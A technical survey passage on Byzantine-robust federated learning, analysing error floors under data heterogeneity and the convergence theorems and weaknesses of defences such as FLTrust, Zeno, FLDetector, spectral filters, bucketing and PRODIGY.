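Allouah and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on MNIST with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and between one and nine attackers that flipped the signs of their updates. They tried the trimmed mean, Krum and two kinds of median, each applied after averaging every update with its nearest neighbours. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were Byzantine. This result is consistent with a breakdown point below one half but doesn't determine its value, because an attack aimed at one digit might succeed with fewer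 attackers.

### The error that robust aggregation leaves

The robustness condition that Chen and colleagues use comes from *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah and others, 2023). It uses a constant $\kappa$ to limit how far a rule's output may lie from the honest average. In *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025) prove that a server relying only on this condition can't guarantee a squared gradient below the order of $\kappa\zeta^2$. They call this the Byzantine error and distinguish it from the optimization error, which shrinks as training continues. They also give a method that matches this lower bound up to a constant factor and doesn't require the losses to be convex.

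The floor depends on how good the rule is. The next table gives $\kappa$ when 10 per cent of clients are Byzantine, calculated from Shi and colleagues' list of proved constants.

| Rule | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|
| Smallest value any rule could have | 0.125 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.84 |
| Coordinate-wise or geometric median | 5.1 |
| Krum | 6.8 |

A value above 1 is a weak guarantee, because it allows the output to be further from the honest average than a typical honest update is. These constants are upper bounds, so the rules may do better in practice.

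Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, extend the result to $(G,B)$-gradient dissimilarity, where the floor is of order

$$\frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}$$

With $\kappa=0.1$, the floor is $0.1G^2$ for $B=0$, $0.2G^2$ for $B^2=5$ and $G^2$ for $B^2=9$. To prove that the floor exists, Ruan and colleagues construct a rule that always satisfies the robustness condition but errs in the same direction every round, so training minimizes a skewed loss.

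They also separate the effect of heterogeneity from that of sampling noise. If clients send momentum, a running average of their recent gradients, the part of the floor that comes from sampling noise disappears, but the part that comes from heterogeneity stays. Ruan and colleagues saw this on MNIST. With 17 honest clients, very uneven data and batches of 64 images, four robust rules did noticeably worse than plain averaging, and momentum made almost no difference. With nearly even data and a batch size of one, momentum closed most of the gap.

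The floors of 2025 and 2026 describe the worst rule that satisfies the robustness condition. They don't apply to detectors that fail the condition, such as Li and colleagues' 2019 detector. Karimireddy and colleagues and Allouah and colleagues proved limits that are harder to avoid, because they apply even to the best possible method, including any detector, as long as the server has only the information clients send.

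### When honest clients agree at the optimum

The floor vanishes if $G=0$, which means all honest gradients are zero at the best model. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that this happens in overparameterized models, which have enough parameters to fit every client's data at once. They prove that training can then reach the optimum despite Byzantine clients if $B$ is small enough.

Adding a second parameter, $y$, shows why this helps. Suppose nine clients have the loss $x^2/2$ as before, and the tenth has $(y-c)^2/2$. The model $x=0$, $y=c$ is best for all ten. Fitting the tenth client's loss does no harm even if that client is Byzantine, because $y$ doesn't affect the other nine losses, so the server no longer has to decide whether the client is honest.

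A larger model can stop common and rare data from competing, but it doesn't help the server tell which of two clients has the correct rare data. Suppose the tenth client is honest and an eleventh, Byzantine client claims the loss $(y+c)^2/2$. The server can't tell whether $y$ should be $c$ or $-c$, and the other nine clients can't help. Here $p=1/10$ and $B^2=9$, so the breakdown point is $1/11$, which equals the attacker's share of the clients.

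The theorem also requires $B^2$ to be small, below $1/(60c_A\delta)$, where $c_A$ measures the quality of the aggregation rule. With $c_A=1$ and 10 per cent Byzantine clients, $B^2$ must be below $1/6$. By the formula above, more than six sevenths of the honest clients would have to share whatever gradient remains. Karimireddy and colleagues note that $B^2$ can always be lowered by allowing a larger constant term, but this brings back the floor. Allouah and colleagues require only $\kappa B^2<1$, which allows any $B^2$ below 8 for an ideal rule with the same share of Byzantine clients.

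Karimireddy and colleagues consider it realistic to assume that modern networks have a common optimum, meaning one set of parameters that is best for every client. This is plausible for digit recognition, since clients agree on what a 7 looks like, but less so for a phone keyboard, where two honest people may finish the same sentence differently. A single model can't predict both endings with certainty, however many parameters it has, unless it also receives information about the user.

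Where the assumption holds, detection should become easier over time. Honest clients' gradients all shrink as training approaches the common optimum, so an attacker that keeps pushing the model away stands out more. A detector could use this only if its threshold fell along with the honest clients' errors.

### What the server's own data can change

The impossibility proofs work only if the server has the same information in both cases. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the algorithm gives identical outputs because it has no information about which clients are honest, and Allouah and colleagues do the same with their two pairs of clients. The server has no data of its own in either proof. Karimireddy and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods overcame non-iid data when the server held the whole training set, but say that these methods don't suit ordinary federated learning. Shi and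 colleagues let the server combine only earlier models and aggregated messages, so it can't take a training step on its own data. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods that score clients with clean server-side data, because such data are often unavailable.

The server can resolve the ambiguity if it holds representative data. In the example with ten clients, suppose each client's data consists of copies of one number, 0 for the first nine clients and $c$ for the tenth. The server holds $m$ examples drawn at random from the honest clients' pooled data. If the tenth client is honest, a tenth of this pool has the value $c$, and the chance that the server has no such example is $0.9^m$. With 44 examples, this chance is below 1 per cent. The server can then keep the tenth client if $c$ appears among the examples and exclude that client otherwise. If only one client in 100 were unusual, the server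 would need 459 examples to bring the chance below 1 per cent.

The server could also ignore the clients and average its own examples. If the tenth client is honest, the typical error of this average is $0.3c/\sqrt{m}$, which falls to $c/20$ at 36 examples. In this toy problem, a sample large enough to judge the clients is therefore almost large enough to replace them. Real networks have far more parameters, and a few hundred examples may be enough to check for a class of data but too few to train on it.

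Server data that lack the rare client's distribution don't help, however many examples or other rare kinds of data they include. If the server's data contain only zeros whether or not the tenth client is honest, the server again has the same information in both cases, and the error of $c/20$ remains. The proportions of each kind of data also matter. If a public dataset contains $c$ but no honest client does, the server will accept an attacker that claims to hold $c$ and end at $c/10$ instead of 0.

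Even with representative data, the server can't determine which of two identical updates is a copy, but it can calculate that a digit with 28 per cent of the weight should have 10 per cent. It could then correct the weights without identifying the attackers.

*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies a semi-verified model, in which a fraction $\alpha$ of a large dataset comes from the distribution of interest, the rest is arbitrary, and the learner also has a few points verified to come from that distribution. The method can work even if most of the data are bad. The learner first produces a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is accurate, and then uses the verified points to choose among them. Informally, about $\log k$ verified points should be enough for $k$ candidates.

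If each client update counts as one data point, this approach could help a server that faces a Byzantine majority. It does less to lower the floor due to heterogeneity. For $\alpha$ below one half, Charikar and colleagues can estimate a mean to within about $\sigma/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of the good data in any direction. For a fixed $\alpha$ above one half, the error is of order $\sigma$, which doesn't shrink as attackers become rarer, whereas the limit $\sqrt{\delta}\,\zeta$ does. The estimate of $\log k$ also doesn't account for how similar the candidates are. In the ten-client example, the server needs dozens of examples to choose between only two candidates, 0 and $c/10$, because they differ only in a tenth of the data.

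*A Data Prism* (2017) applies the semi-verified model to crowdsourcing. Each worker judges a random subset of $n$ true-or-false questions, and only a small fraction of the workers may be reliable. The learner can recover nearly all the answers after checking a number of them that doesn't depend on $n$. This is encouraging for a server with little data, but the setting has no equivalent of honest clients whose data differ, because reliable workers all report the same true answers, apart from random mistakes.

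Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, come closer to federated learning. A learner has a small reference dataset and many outside sources, any number of which may be corrupt. It gives source $i$ a weight $w_i$ according to how closely its data match the reference. They measure the mismatch by the discrepancy

$$d_i = \sup_h |\epsilon_i(h) - \epsilon_T(h)|$$

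where $\epsilon_i(h)$ is the error of a model $h$ on source $i$ and $\epsilon_T(h)$ its error on the target distribution, from which the reference data come. Their theorem limits the trained model's excess error by a sum that includes $2\sum_i w_i d_i$, along with terms for the size of the datasets and the flexibility of the model.

The theorem's guarantee is weak under label skew. Suppose an honest client holds only 3s and 8s, while the reference set has equal numbers of all ten digits. A model that recognizes 3s and 8s but gets every other digit wrong has an error of 0 on the client's data and 0.8 on the target, so $d_i$ is 0.8. If every client holds two digits in equal numbers, the discrepancy term is $2\times0.8=1.6$. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous even if all clients are honest and their combined data match the reference set exactly. The theorem adds up each source's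 discrepancy separately, so differences that cancel out across sources still count. The learner can include the reference set as a source with zero discrepancy, but shifting the weight there means learning mostly from its own small dataset.

Whether the limit of Karimireddy and colleagues applies to a detector depends on where the detector gets its information. It applies in full to DVTG and FedNIA, which use only what clients send. It also applies to BRCA, because a Byzantine client can share data that match its false updates. FREPD gets side information by assuming that the updates of the first five rounds are honest, but these updates help only if clients with the rare data took part in those rounds. The proof does not cover Li and colleagues' 2020 detector, because test data with all the classes would differ between the proof's two cases. But the detector's VAE trains only on the weights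 of models trained on all the classes together, and the paper does not show that it can use this difference to recognize an honest client with two digits.

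## Proofs that exist and the assumptions they need

Several defences have convergence theorems, though none of those described here trains an autoencoder. Some use the server's own data to compute a gradient or a loss and compare the clients with it. Others use only what the clients send, as do the methods covered by Karimireddy and colleagues' lower bound. Most of the theorems assume iid data, and some have gaps that are as important as their assumptions.

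### How FLTrust scores a client

In *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020), the server collects a small, clean root dataset and trains on it in every round, as a client would. About 100 examples should be enough, and people can label that many by hand. Google, for instance, had its employees type on the Gboard keyboard to produce such data for next-word prediction.

Let $g_0$ be the server's own update and $g_i$ that of client $i$. The trust score of the client is

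$$TS_i = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{\langle g_i, g_0\rangle}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_0\|}\right\}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two updates point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and negative if they point apart. The server then rescales every client update to the length of its own and averages them with the trust scores as weights:

$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\|g_0\|}{\|g_i\|}\,g_i$$

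The table gives an example in which the server's update is (1, 0).

| Client update | Trust score | Rescaled update |
|---|---|---|
| Typical honest client: (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Honest client with a small update: (0.3, 0.4) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Attacker pointing backwards: (−3, −4) | 0 | excluded |
| Attacker with a huge update: (28, −96) | 0.28 | (0.28, −0.96) |

The average is about (0.64, 0.41). The last attacker sent an update 100 times as long as the server's, but after rescaling it has no more influence than any other update, and its low trust score reduces that influence further. Rescaling also doubles the length of the second client's update, which Cao and colleagues want because they expect small updates to come mostly from honest clients.

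In the FLTrust paper's experiments, a convolutional network trained with FLTrust on one version of MNIST had an error rate of 4 per cent even when 60 per cent of the clients colluded in an attack designed against FLTrust. FedAvg had the same error rate without attackers.

### FLTrust's theorem

Cao and colleagues also prove a bound on the distance between the trained model $w^t$ and the best model $w^*$. With learning rate $\eta$, it holds with probability at least $1-\epsilon$ for any number of malicious clients:

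$$\|w^t - w^*\| \le r^t\,\|w^0 - w^*\| + \frac{12\,\eta\,\Delta_1}{1-r}$$

Here $r$ is a factor by which the distance should shrink in each round. The second term is the error floor, which stays however long training lasts. It depends on

$$\Delta_1 = \sigma_1\sqrt{\frac{2}{|D_0|}}\,\sqrt{d\ln 6 + \ln(3/\epsilon)}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters, $|D_0|$ the number of examples in the root dataset, and $\sigma_1$ a measure of how much one example's gradient varies in any single direction at the best model.

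The theorem requires the expected loss to be smooth and strongly convex, which rules out the networks in the experiments. It also assumes that each client takes only one gradient step per round, whereas FedAvg was designed for clients that take many. Every client's data and the root dataset must come from the same distribution, which excludes non-iid data.

The floor grows with $\sqrt{d/|D_0|}$. For a small network with 100,000 parameters, 100 root examples and a failure probability of 0.05, $\Delta_1$ is about $60\sigma_1$. With 10,000 examples it is still about $6\sigma_1$, and reducing it to $\sigma_1$ would take about 358,000. The number of honest clients does not appear in the formula, so adding more of them does not lower the floor. Liu, Huang and colleagues criticize most existing robust methods in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*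 because their error grows with the number of parameters.

The rule itself, and not just a crude proof, explains why honest clients don't lower the floor. The combined update is never longer than $g_0$, so it is zero whenever $g_0$ is zero. It can't be zero anywhere else, because every update with a positive trust score points partly in the direction of $g_0$. If the server computes $g_0$ from the whole root dataset, as in the proof, training can stop only where the gradient on that dataset is zero. If the loss on the root dataset has a single minimum, that minimum is the model the server would have reached without any clients, so honest clients can at most speed up training.

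The situation is better with neural networks. A network with 100,000 weights can fit 100 images perfectly in many different ways, and the clients' updates influence which of these training reaches. This may be why FLTrust does much better in experiments than we would expect from its theorem.

### Why the bound does not shrink

The theorem is useful only if $r$ is below 1. Its value is

$$r = \sqrt{1-\frac{\mu^2}{4L^2}} + 24\,\eta\,\Delta_2 + 2\,\eta L$$

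where $\mu$ and $L$ are the smallest and largest curvature of the loss, and $\Delta_2$ is a noise term similar to $\Delta_1$. The proof sets the learning rate at $\eta = \mu/(2L^2)$, so the last term is $\mu/L$. Even with no noise at all, $r$ is then 1.10 for $\mu/L = 0.1$ and 1.87 for $\mu/L = 1$. In fact it is always above 1, since the square root is at least $1-\mu^2/(4L^2)$ and $\mu/L$ is larger than $\mu^2/(4L^2)$. Repeating the proof with another learning rate does not help. The condition for convergence is never met.

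The trouble starts in the first lemma of the proof, which limits the error of the combined gradient to

$$\|g - \nabla F\| \le 3\,\|g_0 - \nabla F\| + 2\,\|\nabla F\|$$

An error with twice the norm of the true gradient can turn $\nabla F$ into $-\nabla F$, so the lemma doesn't rule out a step in the direction of steepest ascent.

A tighter proof could not rescue the claim for any number of malicious clients, because FLTrust can fail if all of them are malicious. Take the loss $\|w\|^2/2$, and suppose that the server knows its gradient exactly. Every client sends the same update, almost perpendicular to the server's, with a cosine similarity of 0.01. Their trust scores are tiny, but the server divides by the sum of the scores, so the combined update has full length. With a learning rate of 0.1, the squared distance from the best model changes in each round by the factor

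$$1 - 2(0.1)(0.01) + 0.1^2 = 1.008$$

After 1,000 rounds, the model is about 54 times as far from the optimum as at the start. If only one of 100 clients is honest and sends the exact gradient, that client receives half of the total weight and the distance shrinks by about 5 per cent per round. FLTrust therefore depends heavily on honest clients, although its proof does not use them.

The FLTrust proof uses only the root dataset and treats every client as a possible attacker, so it doesn't need the assumption that the clients' data is iid. Dropping that assumption wouldn't weaken the bound, but it also wouldn't show that FLTrust handles honest clients with unusual data well.

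### Comparing gradients by distance

Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, use a simpler test. The server computes a gradient $g_0$ from a small clean sample and accepts a client's gradient $g_j$ if

$$\|g_j - g_0\| \le \xi\,\|g_0\|$$

The server then averages the accepted gradients with its own, weighting each by the amount of data used to compute it. This test limits how far an accepted update can be from the server's gradient, while a low reconstruction error does not. With a larger $\xi$, the server accepts more gradients from honest clients but also more harmful ones.

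The theorem again requires a smooth, strongly convex loss and iid data. It has the same form as FLTrust's, with

$$r = \sqrt{1-\eta\mu+\eta^2L^2} + \eta\,\xi L + 8\,\eta\,\Delta_2(1+\xi)$$

and a floor of $4\eta\Delta_1(1+\xi)/(1-r)$. Setting $\xi = 2$ and $\eta = \mu/(2L^2)$ gives exactly FLTrust's bound. But Cao and Lai can choose a smaller $\xi$, and if it is below $\mu/(2L)$ and the noise is low enough, $r$ falls below 1 and the bound does shrink.

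This restriction is severe. In the experiment with synthetic data, the largest curvature was 100 times the smallest, so $\xi$ would have to be below 0.005, but the experiment used 0.267. The restriction is probably stricter than necessary. If the server's gradient is exact, any $\xi$ below 1 leaves the combined gradient pointing partly downhill, so a small enough step lowers the loss.

Cao and Lai acknowledge that their bound is no tighter than the one for a server that trains on its own sample alone. They explain that the bound has to hold even when every client is an attacker. In practice, the clients sped up training. With 100 clients, 60 of which reversed their gradients, it reached a given loss in 140 iterations, compared with 300 for the server's sample alone.

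Their second theorem does give honest clients a role. The server knows an upper limit $p$ on the number of attackers among $m$ clients, and it keeps the $m-p$ gradients closest to its own among those that pass the test. With 50 clients, at most ten of them malicious, and equal amounts of data on the server and each client, the floor is roughly 38 per cent of what it would be with the server's data alone. If more than half of the clients may be malicious, the advantage disappears, because all the gradients the server keeps could come from attackers.

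This second theorem relies on a lemma about false exclusion, which the detector papers never bound. According to the lemma, an honest client passes the test with high probability at any model that training may reach, provided that the server's sample is large and $\xi$ shrinks slowly as the sample grows. The lemma can't hold at the model that minimizes the loss on the server's sample. There $g_0$ is zero, so the test accepts only gradients of exactly zero, but sampling noise makes an honest client's gradient nonzero. Near this model, the server rejects honest clients along with the attackers and continues training alone. The experiments may not show this because they lasted only about 300 iterations.

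With non-iid data the test would reject honest clients much earlier, because training shrinks the server's gradient $g_0$ but not the distance $\zeta$ between it and an honest client's gradient. The client fails the test as soon as the length of $g_0$ drops below $\zeta/\xi$, which is $3.75\zeta$ for $\xi = 0.267$.

### Testing an update by its effect on the loss

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, measure what an update does instead of where it points. The server draws a few fresh examples and computes the loss $f_r$ on them before and after applying a client's gradient $u$ to the current model $x$. The score is

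$$f_r(x) - f_r(x-\eta u) - a\,\|u\|^2$$

so a gradient scores well if it lowers the loss and is not too long. The constant $a$ sets the penalty for length. The server drops the $b$ clients with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

Zeno's theorem does not need a convex loss or an honest majority. At least one of the $m$ clients must be honest, and $b$ must be at least the number $q$ of faulty ones. If the honest gradients are iid with variance at most $V$, Xie and colleagues bound the expected change in the loss after one round:

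$$\mathbb{E}[F(x_{t+1})] - F(x_t) \le -\frac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla F(x_t)\|^2 + \eta\,\frac{(b-q+1)(m-q)}{(m-b)^2}\,V + \frac{(L+\beta)\,\eta^2G}{2}$$

$G$ bounds the mean squared length of honest gradients, and the constant $\beta$ sets the length penalty. A small enough learning rate makes the last term negligible, but the middle term keeps the bound above a certain level. The table gives that level for 20 clients, as a limit on the average squared gradient.

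| Faulty clients ($q$) | Clients dropped ($b$) | Floor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | $0.125\,V$ |
| 4 | 8 | $1.11\,V$ |
| 12 | 12 | $0.25\,V$ |
| 12 | 16 | $5\,V$ |

According to the formula, dropping four clients too many does far more harm than facing 12 attackers instead of four. Because the data are iid, $V$ is only sampling noise.

Xie and colleagues conclude that the server could, in theory, compute the scores from a single example, since the bound does not depend on how noisy $f_r$ is. This conclusion fails in a simple case. Let the model be one number $x$ with true loss $x^2/2$, where each example adds a term $zx$ to the loss and $z$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The model is already at its best value, 0. An honest client and an attacker each send a gradient, the server keeps one of the two, and the learning rate is 0.1.

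The attacker sends 18, which would move the model to −1.8 and raise the true loss by 1.62. But if the server's example has $z = 1$, the loss on that example falls from 0 to $1.62 - 1.8 = -0.18$, a larger drop than the honest gradient can produce (at most 0.095). The server therefore accepts the attacker's gradient half the time, and the true loss rises by about 0.81 on average. With a negligible length penalty, the theorem's limit is 0.105.

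The attacker knows nothing about the server's example, but the server picks the gradient with the best score, and when scores are noisy this is often a bad gradient that scored well by chance. Using more examples reduces this effect, so the theorem would need a term that depends on the number of examples. Xie and colleagues used four examples per round in their first experiments and report that Zeno worked even when most clients were faulty.

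They also state a result for clients with different data, in which the floor contains a term of order $b/m$. The result assumes that the loss on the server's examples equals, on average, the loss over all clients' data. In their example, the server holds the entire training set. This setup suits volunteer computing, in which a server hands out parts of its own dataset to strangers' machines. In federated learning, a server with all the data would need the clients only for their computing power.

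In *ByGARS* (2020), Regatti, Chen and Gupta replace the single-round score with a reputation that the server updates during training, using an auxiliary dataset. They prove convergence for strongly convex losses and any number of attackers, but only if the attackers multiply gradients by random noise, which is a small part of what a Byzantine client could do.

### Filters that use clients' histories

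In *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018), a server without data combines each client's current and past gradients and filters out clients that deviate. The method requires a majority of clients to be honest. Cao and Lai describe it as a method for convex problems with many parameters, and Xie and colleagues say it has the best possible sample complexity, meaning that no other method needs fundamentally fewer examples. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Ebrahimian and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to non-convex losses.

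Karimireddy and colleagues class both methods as defences for iid data. A simplified filter shows why the iid assumption matters. Suppose the server sums each client's deviations from the average in some direction, and excludes a client once the sum exceeds three times the standard deviation expected from chance. If the noise in one round has standard deviation $\sigma$, the limit after $T$ rounds is $3\sigma\sqrt{T}$. A client with a constant bias $c$ reaches a sum of $cT$, so it crosses the limit after $9\sigma^2/c^2$ rounds. The filter therefore takes 900 rounds to exclude an attacker with a bias of $0.1\sigma$, but only 36 to exclude an honest client whose unusual data shift its gradient by $0.5\sigma$.

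FLDetector, which excluded about a third of honest clients in Dou and colleagues' test without attackers, checks whether a client's updates are consistent with one another. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, explain that the server predicts each update from the client's earlier ones and flags the client if the predictions fail in several rounds. The prediction is based on a mean value theorem. If $w_t$ is the shared model in round $t$ and $H$ an estimate of the curvature of the loss, the server expects

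$$\hat g_t^i = g_{t-1}^i + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

All clients share the same $H$. If client $i$'s loss has constant curvature $H_i$, the prediction for an honest update is wrong by exactly $(H_i - H)(w_t - w_{t-1})$. So the check penalizes an honest client for having a different curvature, but not for having a different best model. Label skew can also change the curvature, because data from a client with only two digits contains little information about the weights that recognize the other eight.

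By the same formula, a client that flips the sign of its gradients also flips the sign of the change in them, so its prediction error is large as long as the model keeps moving. But a Byzantine client that invents a loss and correctly reports that loss's gradients is as predictable as an honest client. The tenth client in the ten-client example, which answers every request with $x-c$, would pass every time.

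FedRecover repairs a model after a detector has found the attackers. For smooth and strongly convex losses, its theorem bounds the distance between the repaired model and one retrained without the detected clients. The theorem takes the detector's decisions as given, so an honest client that the detector removed is excluded from both models.

Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues say in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* that FLDetector cannot work with highly heterogeneous data. Their own filter, FLANDERS, is closer to a trained detector. The server fits a forecasting model to the sequence of past client models and treats a client as an outlier if its new model is far from the forecast. FLANDERS needs no server-side data. Their tests on several kinds of non-iid data included rounds in which attackers far outnumbered honest clients.

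FLANDERS depends on honest clients being more predictable than malicious ones. To support this assumption, Gabrielli and colleagues compared successive models from one honest and one malicious client over 50 rounds on MNIST. The honest client was significantly more predictable under all four attacks. However, their calculation treats a network's parameters as independent, which is doubtful because training adjusts them together. They also compared only one honest client, so the result doesn't show how much predictability varies among honest clients with different data. That variation determines how many honest clients a threshold would exclude.

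### Spectral filters

A spectral filter looks for the direction in which the clients' updates vary most, and removes the updates that lie furthest out along it. The reasoning is that attackers who want to move the average must push in a common direction, which increases the variance there. Suppose that 20 of 100 clients are attackers and all of them lie at distance $R$ from the honest average. They add

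$$0.8 \times 0.2 \times R^2 = 0.16R^2$$

to the variance in that direction. If the server tolerates an added variance of $s^2$, the attackers can go no further than $R = 2.5s$, and they move the average by at most $0.5s$.

The filter suits non-iid data because honest updates can differ, as long as their variance in every direction stays within a known limit. Data and Diggavi analysed spectral methods for heterogeneous data in two papers, from 2020 and 2021, according to Karimireddy and colleagues. The second paper allows clients to take several local steps. Karimireddy and colleagues object that the convergence rates do not match those of ordinary training when there are no attackers, and that computing time grows at least with the square of the number of parameters. The FEMNIST classifier has 1.68 million parameters, so the server would need about 2.8 trillion operations, up to a constant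 factor, each time it combines the updates.

### Bucketing

Karimireddy and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a step before any ordinary robust rule. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into buckets of $s$, averages each bucket and applies the rule to the averages. In the example of 21 honest clients, eleven at −1 and ten at +1, the median was −1. With buckets of two, roughly half of the pairs contain one client of each kind and average 0, so the median of the bucket averages is almost always 0, close to the true mean.

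Bucketing with buckets of size $s$ divides the squared distance between honest inputs by $s$ in expectation, but one Byzantine client spoils its whole bucket. If five of 25 clients (20 per cent) are Byzantine, they can spoil five of 13 buckets of two (38 per cent). With buckets of three, they could spoil five of nine, and no rule that relies on an honest majority would be safe.

In the theory, $s$ is therefore the largest share of Byzantine inputs the rule can tolerate, divided by the actual share $\delta$ and rounded down. The tolerable share is just under a half for the geometric median and just under a quarter for Krum. If honest updates have an expected squared distance of at most $\rho^2$ from one another, these two rules with bucketing have an expected squared error of order $\delta\rho^2$. For the coordinate-wise median, the proved error bound is larger by a factor of $d$, the number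 of parameters. Karimireddy and colleagues suspect that this factor comes from their way of measuring distance, since the coordinate-wise median often did better than Krum in practice.

They then combine any rule of this quality with momentum. If the loss is smooth with constant $L$, each client's sampling noise has variance at most $\sigma^2$, and the starting loss is $F^0$ above the minimum, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is at most of the order

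$$c\,\delta\zeta^2 + \sigma\sqrt{\frac{LF^0}{T}\Big(c\,\delta+\frac{1}{n}\Big)} + \frac{LF^0}{T}$$

where $n$ is the number of clients and $c$ depends on the rule. The loss need not be convex, and clients may hold different data as long as the heterogeneity stays below $\zeta^2$. The second and third terms vanish with time. The first stays, and it matches the lower bound of order $\delta\zeta^2$, so no method that relies on client messages alone can do fundamentally better under these assumptions.

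Unlike FLTrust's bound, this one accounts for the honest clients, through the term $1/n$. Without attackers, 100 clients reduce the variance of the sampling noise a hundredfold, as in ordinary training. With 10 per cent Byzantine clients and $c = 1$, the bracket rises from 0.01 to 0.11, so training needs about 11 times as many rounds to reduce the second term to the same level.

Bucketing also improves accuracy when there are no attackers. The next table gives the percentages for the version of MNIST in which each digit is rarer than the one before.

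| Rule | Non-iid | Non-iid, buckets of two |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4 | 95.6 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 |

Krum gained much less than the two medians. It also did badly under the mimic attack, even with buckets of two, but the theorem does not cover that case. With 20 per cent Byzantine clients, the theorem applies to Krum only without bucketing, because Krum's tolerance is below 25 per cent.

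Bucketing requires that the server know an upper bound on $\delta$, that the set of Byzantine clients stay fixed, and that each client send momentum instead of the result of many local steps. Like other robust aggregation methods, it doesn't identify the Byzantine clients.

*PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) excludes clients and needs no server-side data. Each client's score is the product of two numbers. The first rises as the client's update gets closer to the others, not counting its nearest and furthest neighbours. The second rises with the variation among its nearest neighbours, on the theory that overly similar updates suggest collusion. If the server allows for $f$ attackers, it removes the $f$ clients with the lowest scores.

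This directly counters copying. If $f$ attackers send exact copies of one honest update, each has $f$ identical updates in its neighbourhood, so its variation and score are zero and the server excludes it. The server also excludes the honest client they copied, which scores zero for the same reason, even if it is the only client with a rare class. In experiments by Ergisi and colleagues on CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, PRODIGY remained effective on very uneven data where other defences failed.

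### The theorems compared

Only the second theorem of Cao and Lai comes with a claim about how often the server excludes honest clients. The other theorems bound the final model or the gradients during training.

| Method | Server data needed | Non-iid data allowed | What the theorem bounds | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLTrust | Small root dataset | No | Final model | The condition for convergence never holds |
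| Cao and Lai, number of attackers unknown | Small clean sample | No | Final model | No better than training on the sample alone |
| Cao and Lai, upper limit known | Small clean sample | No | Final model and false exclusion | Honest clients fail the test near the server's own optimum |
| Zeno, iid clients | A few fresh examples per round | No | Gradients during training | Ignores luck in the choice of examples |
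| Zeno, differing clients | Examples representing all clients' data | Yes | Gradients during training | In the example given, the server holds the entire training set |
| History-based filters | None | No | Final model | Honest majority with iid data |
| Spectral filters | None | Yes | Final model | Computing time grows with $d^2$ |
| Bucketing with momentum | None | Yes | Gradients during training | Floor of order $\delta\zeta^2$, and no client is identified |
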